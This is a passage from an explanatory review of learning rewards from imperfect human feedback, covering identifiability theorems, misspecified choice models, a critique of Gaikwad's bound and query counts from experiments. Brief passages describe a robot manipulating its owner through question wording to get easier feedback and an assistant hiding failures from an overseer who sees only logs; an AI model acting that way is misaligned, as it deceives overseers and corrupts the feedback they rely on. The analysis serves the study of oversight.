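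When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One has a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Another has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it. Each needs only a few lines of code beyond the program for the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible pair also takes only a few more lines, and it gives the opposite reward with exactly the same behaviour.

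Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. One reason is that it includes a judgement about which of her choices are mistakes, and a description of her behaviour doesn't need one.

This last step is open to dispute because a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a contrived language could make the reasonable pair the shortest, so they limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

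A more serious objection is that the same reasoning seems to rule out much of physics. Physicists explain what they observe with laws and starting conditions. A single "law" that contains the entire history of the universe and needs no starting conditions would fit just as well, and a program for it could generate that history from the real laws with a few extra lines. Yet preferring simpler explanations appears to serve physicists well. If the shortest program for the owner's behaviour works out what she does from what she wants, then the absurd pairs must contain that program plus a few lines, which makes the reasonable pair the shortest. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, a ten-bit advantage gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

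Those odds come entirely from the prior, and no observation can improve them. They also depend on the owner having something like a reward function that produces her behaviour. If the shortest description of what people do refers to neurons and habits but not to reward, the reasonable pair may have no advantage.

### Small errors in the choice rule

Lang and colleagues cite work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate which shows that even small errors in a model of how people choose can lead to wrong inferences about the reward. Designers will usually have some idea of how people choose, but they can't count on a nearly correct feedback model to produce a nearly correct reward.

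Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.95 per step, but the robot assumes it is 0.99. She is indifferent between a small treat worth 3.6 now and a tidy garage worth 10 in 20 steps, because 0.95²⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.6. The robot infers from her indifference that the garage is worth 3.6/0.99²⁰, or about 4.4. For a project that takes 100 steps, the same error makes the robot undervalue the result by a factor of about 60.

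Occasional slips matter most when the stakes are high, as with the owner whose steady 10% error rate led the robot to underrate the harm of a broken vase. Rarer slips can do the same. Suppose an owner follows the Bradley–Terry formula but presses the wrong button one time in a hundred. If one clean is worth 1 more to her than another, the robot infers a gap of 0.98. But if a burnt carpet is worth 30 less to her than an undamaged one, the robot infers a gap of only 4.6, the same as it would infer if the true gap were 300.

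The robot can also be wrong about which options its owner had, a mistake that Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan named choice set misspecification in 2020. Suppose the owner values vacuuming at 3, mopping at 1 and sweeping at 0, and chooses each with probability proportional to eᴿ, where R is the chore's value (the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options). Her vacuum cleaner is away for repair, but the robot thinks it is in the cupboard and sees her mop or sweep every morning. If she could vacuum, she would pass it up only 16% of the time, while an owner who valued it at −1 would pass it up 91% of the time. If the robot initially considered these two values equally likely, after five mornings it has odds of about 6,700 to 1 that she dislikes vacuuming.

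The opposite mistake is much less harmful. Suppose she also has a steam cleaner that the robot doesn't know about, and she never uses it. Under this formula, the ratio of her chance of mopping to her chance of sweeping doesn't depend on what else is available, so the robot still draws the right conclusions about the tools it knows. It only fails to learn that she doesn't like steam cleaning.

### A true reward just outside the list

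The robot may correctly model how its overseer answers and still lack the right hypothesis about the reward. A common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, which is rarely exactly true. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study the case where some weighted sum is within ε of the true reward for every option. The agent can query any of k options. Each query returns that option's exact reward, which is more than a human overseer could offer, so the remaining difficulties come entirely from the missing hypothesis.

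If the weighted sum were exact, d well-chosen queries would reveal all the weights. With a small error, the agent may have to query about half the options on average, however many there are. Suppose each option has a feature vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are nearly at right angles. The number of such vectors that fit grows exponentially with d, the number of features. Now suppose one option has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. With that option's features as the weights, the weighted sum is exactly 1 for that option and within ε of 0 for every other. So the reward is within ε of a weighted sum, whichever option is the good one. This is version B of the cleaning problem again, and finding the good option takes (k + 1)/2 queries on average.

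How many queries the agent needs depends on how good an option it insists on. Let a be the largest loss it will accept. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some features and enough options, any method that always succeeds needs at least

½ exp( (d − 1)(ε/a)² / 8 )

queries. But if a is greater than 2ε(1 + √(2d)), about 4d ln ln d + 16 queries are enough for any features. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, an agent that insists on a loss barely above 0.01 may need at least 118,000 queries, while one that accepts a loss of about 0.3 needs at most some 630.

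The factor of √d arises because the agent looks for the option with the highest predicted reward, and the prediction for that option can be much less accurate than the average prediction. When the goal is only to predict the rewards of randomly drawn options, the typical error stays close to ε.

Regret shows where more queries stop helping. When each observation is noisy, Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm has regret over T rounds of at most order √(dT) + εT√d, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features. The first term comes from ordinary learning, and its average per round shrinks as T grows. The second grows in proportion to T, so with 100 features and ε = 0.01 the agent may keep losing 0.1 in every round. The two terms are equal when T = 1/ε², which is 10,000 here. After that, the missing hypothesis accounts for most of the bound, and Lattimore and colleagues show that no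 method can do much better when there are about as many options as rounds.

### Wishes that change or depend on the question

All these models assume the owner's preferences are fixed. Suppose instead that each day she has a 2% chance of switching between preferring quick cleans and thorough ones. The robot asks her once a day, and she answers correctly 60% of the time. If the robot knows about the switching, it can never start a day more than 98% sure of her preference, which is odds of 49 to 1. That day's answer can raise the odds to at most 73.5 to 1, however many questions the robot asked on earlier days.

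A robot that assumes its overseer's wishes never change can do much worse. If she prefers thorough cleans for 200 days, the answers for "thorough" typically lead by 40. After she changes her mind, the lead shrinks by about one answer every five days, so the robot follows her old wish for about another 200 days, and for longer if it had spent more time learning that wish.

She may also have no view until the robot asks. Suppose she has never thought about old newspapers. If the robot asks "Shall I clear these away?" she says yes 70% of the time, but if it asks "Shall I throw out your newspapers?" she says yes only 30% of the time. A robot that assumes her answers are 60% accurate and uses the first wording 100 times reaches odds of about 11 million to 1 that she wants them gone. With the second wording, it reaches the same odds that she wants to keep them. If it uses the two wordings equally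 often, it stays undecided. When she has no prior view, there may be no true hypothesis for the robot to find, and regret has no clear benchmark.

The robot can also influence its owner through how it words its questions. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the concern that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. A robot rewarded whenever the owner is content with the newspapers could do well by asking the question that leads to less work. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates a person when it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves her own reward badly. To apply this test, somebody must already know which parts of her behaviour express her wishes and which are mistakes.

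### Gaikwad's bound for biased feedback

Gaikwad's working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* tries to turn biased feedback into a lower bound on queries. The agent meets random situations, and a share α of them are "hard". In the easy situations, the labels are coin tosses. There are two possible worlds, + and −, whose rewards differ only in the hard situations. There, the label favours the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second. Let g be the average value lost by following the best policy for the wrong world. Gaikwad's bound is that after n queries, any method loses at least

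(g/4) · exp(−nακ)

in one of the worlds, where κ is the information per query in a hard situation. The second result concerns an agent with an oracle that tells it which situations are hard. Such an agent can bring the loss down to η with at most ln(g/η)/(2αε²) queries.

In the September 2025 version, the two worlds appear to produce identical labels. Suppose there are two actions, a and b. In the first world, a is better, and the label favours a with probability 1/2 + ε. In the second world, the reward is reversed, so b is better, and the label favours b with probability 1/2 − ε. It therefore favours a with probability 1/2 + ε, as in the first world. The reversed reward and the reversed bias cancel, so the information per query is zero instead of κ.

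The lower bound is then true but much too weak, because any method loses at least g/2 in one of the worlds, however many queries it makes. The oracle result fails, because knowing which situations are hard doesn't help if the labels there are the same in both worlds. Letting the label favour the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in both worlds easily repairs the construction, but the feedback is then only noisy, so the theorem is no longer about bias.

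Even after this repair, the formula counts the situations the agent sees, not the queries it makes. The agent sees each situation before deciding whether to ask, so it can skip the easy ones. The proof limits the number of hard situations among n rounds to nα on average, which is correct for situations seen. But if an agent asks only in hard situations, like the robot that asked only about allergic guests, α affects how long it waits for them and not how many queries it makes. The oracle result has the same problem. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and a target of 1% of g, its formula gives about 23,000 situations the agent has to look at, but the agent asks about 230 questions. The repaired bound doesn't really need the oracle either, because the bound covers every method, including one whose designer built in the list of hard situations.

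A third theorem covers an oracle that misses some of the hard situations, and its proof contains a similar slip. If the oracle finds only half of them but raises no false alarms, the agent has to look at 46,000 situations, yet 230 questions are still enough.

The bound also gives little support to the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". It falls exponentially with n, so the number of situations it requires grows only logarithmically with the accuracy. For the same α and ε, it requires about 4,000 situations to get the loss down to 1% of g and about 6,800 to get it down to 0.1%. An agent that can keep asking will close a gap of this kind, but the gap never closes in the construction as written, where the labels carry no information about which world is real.

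Another part of the paper holds despite these problems. Gaikwad considers an agent that favours situations with a high learned score s, so that each becomes exp(λs) times as likely before rescaling. The share of hard situations grows with λ as long as they tend to have higher scores than the rest. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and the learned reward overrates them, scoring them 2 and the others 0. The hard share is about 7% at λ = 1 and 80% at λ = 3. So a feedback model that is wrong about only 1% of cases can be wrong about most of the cases that a strongly optimising agent brings about. The paper describes simulations that could test this but reports no results from them.

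### What can restore identifiability

When an overseer judges from incomplete information, the most direct remedy is to show her more. Suppose the software user could inspect everything the assistant did before comparing a hidden failure with a visible one. She would then choose the visible one 88% of the time if hiding makes the failure worse for her by 2, and 12% of the time if hiding makes it better by 2. κ is then 1.5, so the two-hypothesis bound is only about two full inspections at an error rate of 5%, whereas comparisons between ordinary logs might never have been enough, however many she made. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few laborious judgements of this kind with many easy ones. This assumes that somebody can make everything visible and that the user can understand what she sees.

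They also suggest letting people ask the AI system what happened. For this to work, the system must report truthfully, and someone must translate its internal concepts into human ones. This is closely related to the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, which Lang and colleagues described as unsolved in 2024.

If the overseer can't see more, the robot can try to work out what she believes. Lang and Forré assume that she thinks in terms of features, such as "the floor is clean" and "the vase is intact", and scores a recording by adding up the values she places on the features she believes are present. Suppose she gives 5 to a recording in which she believes both are true, and 1 to one in which she believes the floor is clean but the vase is broken. If the robot knows these beliefs, it can calculate that the clean floor is worth 1 to her and the intact vase 4. If the vase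 in the first recording was actually broken outside the camera's view, the robot can then calculate that its behaviour was worth 1 to her, although she gave it 5.

The beliefs have to vary enough for this to work. If she believes the vase is intact in every recording, her scores never show how much the vase contributes to the total. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity about returns remains. This holds, for example, when weighted sums of the beliefs she forms can produce every combination of features that can occur. In the earlier paper, Lang and colleagues proved that if no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

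Lang and Forré show that the robot does not need an exact list of a real person's features, which nobody has. It can use a longer list of its own if her features are weighted sums of those on the list, in a way that also fits her beliefs. They propose taking such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model, which they hope contain whatever people care about. The proposal is preliminary, and it assumes that her values are a weighted sum of features.

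A tester can also audit the overseer on questions whose right answers are known. The robot's owner could discover this way that her answers from photographs are right only 40% of the time. Distinguishing 40% accuracy from 60% at an error rate of 5% takes at least 33 such questions on average, about as many answers as the original question seemed to need. The test questions must resemble the ones that matter, and somebody must know the answers without relying on the same photographs. If the overseer's answers are reversed on only 1% of questions and nobody knows which kind, the tester needs about 300 random questions for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

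Other kinds of evidence help when their errors have different causes from the errors in the owner's answers. The cautious robot had reached odds of 9 to 1 in favour of quick cleans and could get no further. Suppose it now watches the owner clean five times, and she picks the kind of clean she prefers 80% of the time. If she prefers thorough cleans, she will typically clean thoroughly four times and quickly once, which multiplies the odds in favour of thorough cleans by 4³ = 64, bringing them to about 7 to 1. But if she cleans quickly to take a good photograph, her behaviour repeats the error in her answers, and the robot becomes surer of the wrong conclusion.

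None of these remedies gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because each assumes something about how a person's behaviour relates to her wishes. They call such assumptions normative, and argue that people already share many of them, since people often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally. A designer might assume, for instance, that the owner usually gets what she wants in simple tasks she knows well. That would rule out the pair with the opposite reward, but the designer can't confirm the assumption by observation alone, because the theorem applies to simple tasks too.

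## How many queries experiments have needed

People have taught AI agents complicated tasks with a few hundred to a few thousand imperfect answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the tasks' reward functions. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model, while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward.

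On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers per task produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers per game gave more mixed results. Agents improved a lot in most games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The contractors took three to five seconds to answer each question, so each task or game took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

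For comparison, a program also answered the same kind of question, always according to the true reward. On the robotics tasks, a human answer was usually worth 50% to 100% as much as one of the program's. On the Atari games, human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program, which makes each human answer worth about 60% as much. If an answer's worth is proportional to the information it carries, 50% corresponds to a person who is right 89% of the time, and 60% to one who is right 92% of the time. These accuracies are rough estimates, because human answers may also have been worth less for another reason: the contractors worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated their answers on a few stages of training.

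Sometimes people did better than the program. In a driving game, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which gave the agent more guidance than the game's own score.

The researchers themselves answered the questions for three behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300.

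To choose its questions, the agent used three neural networks to predict the person's choice for many pairs of clips, then asked about the pairs on which their predictions varied most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random. When the agent asked all its questions at the start, they covered only the behaviour of an untrained agent, and the learned reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

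A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), combined comparisons with demonstrations on nine games. Its agents beat pure imitation in seven games and outperformed humans in two.

### Choosing what an exoskeleton user should try next

Questions take much longer to answer when the overseer has to experience each option. Someone testing an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer walk, must walk with each new setting before she can compare it with the last one. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, assume that each walk takes two minutes. They use 30 simulated users to study how few comparisons a robot could manage with.

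Each simulated user has a hidden reward function, scaled from 0 to 1, over eight outcomes that stand for things like the energy she spends. The robot controls eight settings and must learn both how they affect the outcomes and how much the user values each outcome.

Park and Collins compare three ways of picking the next setting. The simplest is to pick at random. The second uses mutual information, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward:

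mutual information = H₂(average prediction) − average of H₂(each prediction),

where H₂ is the entropy of a yes/no answer. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. One predicts that the user will prefer the new setting with probability 90%, the other with probability 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The answer is therefore worth 0.53 bits. If both reward functions predict 50%, the answer is just as hard to guess but worth nothing, because it is a coin toss under either one.

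This rule works less well when the robot can't predict outcomes accurately. It scores each setting by the outcomes the robot expects, so the user may end up comparing outcomes quite different from those the robot had planned.

The third rule, boundary lookahead, takes this into account. The robot first collects a set of possible settings. For each one, it is still unsure whether the user would prefer it to the last setting she tried, and it could learn to predict the outcome better. For each setting it might try next, the robot works out how the trial would change its predictions of both outcomes and answers. It picks the trial it expects to leave the least uncertainty across the whole set. A trial therefore scores well if it helps the robot predict the answers to many questions it hasn't asked.

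To predict 90% of the test comparisons correctly, the robot needed 958 random queries, 563 chosen by mutual information, or 413 chosen by boundary lookahead. Boundary lookahead would save a real user about 18 hours compared with random choice, but answering its queries would still take her nearly 14 hours.

### Why close calls take most of the queries

The test pairs were divided equally among reward differences of 0.02 to 0.04, 0.04 to 0.08, 0.08 to 0.16, and more than 0.16. When Park and Collins tested only pairs that differed by at least 0.08, boundary lookahead reached 90% accuracy after about 50 queries instead of 413. Only the test had changed, so the robot could still ask about pairs with smaller differences.

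Close calls take more queries partly because the answers are less reliable. The simulated user picks the worse option 24% of the time when the gap between the options is 0.02, 8% of the time when it is 0.04, and only 0.2% of the time when it is 0.08. By the two-hypothesis bound, with an error rate of 5%, the robot needs at least 4.4 answers on average to learn which option is better by asking directly about two options with a gap of 0.02. One answer is enough when the gap is 0.08.

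The robot must also predict comparisons that the user has never made, so the errors in its reward estimates must be small relative to the gap between the options. Suppose its estimate for each option has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. It gets the order wrong 24% of the time for two options that are 0.03 apart, but only 0.2% of the time for two that are 0.12 apart. If the errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers, as they do for a simple average, halving the gap quadruples the number of queries needed for the same accuracy.

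A robot that only needs a good setting can often leave it unclear which of two nearly equal settings is better, because picking the slightly worse one does the user little harm. When Park and Collins let the robot pick the best setting from the full range after 1,000 queries, boundary lookahead did about as well as mutual information. Boundary lookahead did better than mutual information when they then restricted the range in 210 different ways, as a change of device or new safety limits might.

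A robot that wrongly assumed the reward was a weighted sum of the outcomes stopped improving before it reached 90% accuracy, and more queries didn't help. Leaving out an outcome the user cared about also raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes did much less harm.

### Allowing for false answers

Xie and colleagues tested their batch-cutting algorithm on six simulated control tasks. A program answered the questions according to the true reward, and the researchers flipped some of its answers. The algorithm keeps 16 neural networks as a sample of the remaining reward hypotheses. It asks about a pair of clips only if at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the majority.

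After each batch of ten answers, the algorithm keeps the hypotheses that agree with at least eight of them and discards the rest. This allows for 20% false answers. If the algorithm required all ten to agree, a single false answer would permanently eliminate the true reward. The looser rule protects the true reward but removes fewer of the others, so the researchers gave the algorithm more queries.

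| Task | Queries with no false answers | Queries with 20% false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 500 | 800 |
| Walking on two legs | 800 | 1,200 |
| Standing up from lying down (humanoid) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 300 | 400 |
| Turning a toy bunny in a robot hand | 300 | 400 |
| Standing on the hind legs (four-legged robot) | 800 | 1,200 |

These numbers are the limits the researchers set, and fewer queries might have been enough. An answer that is false 20% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits, so collecting the same amount of information would take 3.6 times as many answers as when every answer is true. The researchers raised the limits by no more than 60%, and by as little as a third, so either the original limits were higher than necessary or the robots learned less under the new ones. Scores did fall slightly on most tasks.

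Without false answers, the algorithm did about as well as a standard method based on the Bradley–Terry model. With 30% false answers, it scored 417 on the walking task, compared with 277 for the standard method and 473 for a robot given the true reward.

The algorithm's guarantee holds only if no batch contains more false answers than the algorithm allows for. A person who is wrong at random 20% of the time would give three or more false answers in 32% of batches of ten. Any of these batches could eliminate the true reward, so the designer would need to allow for more than the average of two false answers per batch.

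### Ten queries and a large collection of recordings

The smallest counts come from robots that start with a large collection of recorded behaviour. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allowed ten queries per task. The robot learns a reward function from the ten answers, uses it to label all the recordings, and then learns a policy from them without further practice. *OPRIDE* doesn't specify in its main text whether people or a program answered the queries.

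Their rule for choosing questions is based on long-term value instead of immediate reward. The robot learns several reward functions that fit the answers so far and calculates the value of each recording under each function. It then asks about the pair of recordings whose difference in value varies most across the functions. This avoids questions about details of the reward that hardly affect which policy is best.

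On ten robot-arm tasks, the method averaged a score of 65, compared with 57 for the best competing method and about 30 for one that picks questions by disagreement about the reward. In a separate test on seven tasks, Yang and colleagues changed only how the robot chose its questions. The average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions picked by disagreement and 83 with their own rule. Disagreement therefore did no better than random choice, much as Christiano and colleagues had found on some of their tasks.

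Ten yes/no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 hypotheses, so the robot must get most of what it knows from the recordings. Yang and colleagues tested this by training robots on the same recordings with a reward of zero everywhere. Ten answers made almost no difference on a task in which the arm pushes an object, where the robot scored 58 with zero reward and 59 with the answers, but they raised its score on a sweeping task from 29 to 79.

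### Active selection for language models

In work on language models, this kind of selection is usually called *active preference learning*. Each question asks which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten papers on the subject since 2023, several of which use D-optimal design to choose the comparisons. The measured savings in queries vary widely.

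Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report one of the larger reductions in queries in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers. A reward model estimates each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picks two answers for a large language model, rather than a person, to compare. One of the paper's two new selection rules draws two reward functions at random from the reward model's current probability distribution over reward functions, then pairs the best answer under one with the worst answer under the other.

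Models trained on the selected comparisons matched or outperformed models trained on data from fixed selection methods, using as little as a sixth as much labelled data. Some of those methods pick pairs at random, while others have the judge rate four or all 30 answers to each prompt, so the saving over random choice alone may be different.

Both new rules favour pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. The judge's choice is then easy to predict, so it reveals little about the reward. But Melikidze and colleagues want good training data, and they build on earlier evidence that a language model learns well from pairs with a large difference in quality. The best question for training a model may therefore be a poor one for identifying the reward.

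In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. The judges were reward models and GPT-5-family language models.

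Given the same number of comparisons, active selection did no better than random choice in most tests and worse in some. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long, a delay that might have been acceptable if it had saved human time.

Active selection did prevent some failures. In the harmlessness tests with the smaller model, Gemma-2B, and one of the judges, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 percentage points on average, because a few runs collapsed. Active selection hardly changed accuracy. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

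The two groups may disagree because their answers came from different sources. Oh and colleagues took all their answers from the model they were training, and they suspect that almost any pair is informative enough. Melikidze and colleagues took theirs from 30 models of very different quality, which leaves more room for a selection rule to help. Oh and colleagues also tested only one rule. Neither result shows how much time active selection would save human annotators.

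### From agreement to accuracy

Designers can estimate how accurately people answer from how often they agree with each other. Freedman and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% to 37%, which means that two annotators agree on 63% to 77% of comparisons.

Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each annotator finds it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

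a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

if they are right more often than wrong. An agreement rate of 77% corresponds to an accuracy of 87%, and a rate of 63% to an accuracy of 75%. By the two-hypothesis bound, a robot with an error rate of 5% then needs at least 1.9 answers on average in the first case and 4.6 in the second. The experiments used hundreds of answers because they had to separate many reward functions, not two.

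These assumptions matter a great deal. Annotators would also agree 77% of the time if 54% of the comparisons were easy enough that everyone got them right and the rest were coin tosses. Collecting more than one answer per comparison would then be no help, because one is enough for an easy comparison and no number would settle the rest. Annotators who share a mistake, such as preferring wordy responses, agree more often than their accuracy justifies. Annotators who want different things may disagree even if each answers without error.

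Asking the same person the same question again later helps to separate these cases. If she repeats her earlier answer 90% of the time and her slips are independent, the formula gives a 95% chance that any one answer reflects her settled view. If two such people agree only 77% of the time, slips alone can't explain it, because people with the same settled views would agree 90% of the time. The remaining disagreement comes from lasting differences between them, and asking either of them again won't remove it. Repeating the question also won't reveal a mistake that she makes every time.

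Unreliable answers also limit what a test can show. If annotators are right 87% of the time, even a perfect reward function will contradict 13% of their answers. Park and Collins could aim for 10% error because they knew their simulated users' true rewards. For real people, they advise basing the target on how reliably those people answer.

### Why a count can't confirm a worst-case bound

Boundary lookahead needed 413 queries in tests with 30 simulated users, but another method might need only 200. The result therefore doesn't establish a worst-case lower bound, which must hold for every method. A count below such a bound wouldn't refute it either, since the tested tasks may be easier than the worst case. For example, ten queries were enough for some robot-arm tasks because the recordings already contained most of the necessary information. Tests on random comparisons also tend to miss the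 rare cases in which some hypotheses differ, and these cases can make a worst-case bound high.

The bounds also limit the probability of failure, which a few runs can't measure. Yang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both averaged their results over five runs, but a method that fails 30% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human answers.

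Experiments are better suited to testing how the number of queries grows. A researcher could halve the reward gap, keep everything else the same, and check whether a given method needs four times as many answers. With a simulated overseer, this tests the method under a feedback model that is correct by construction. Using human overseers would also test whether people's mistakes depend on the reward gap as they do in the model.
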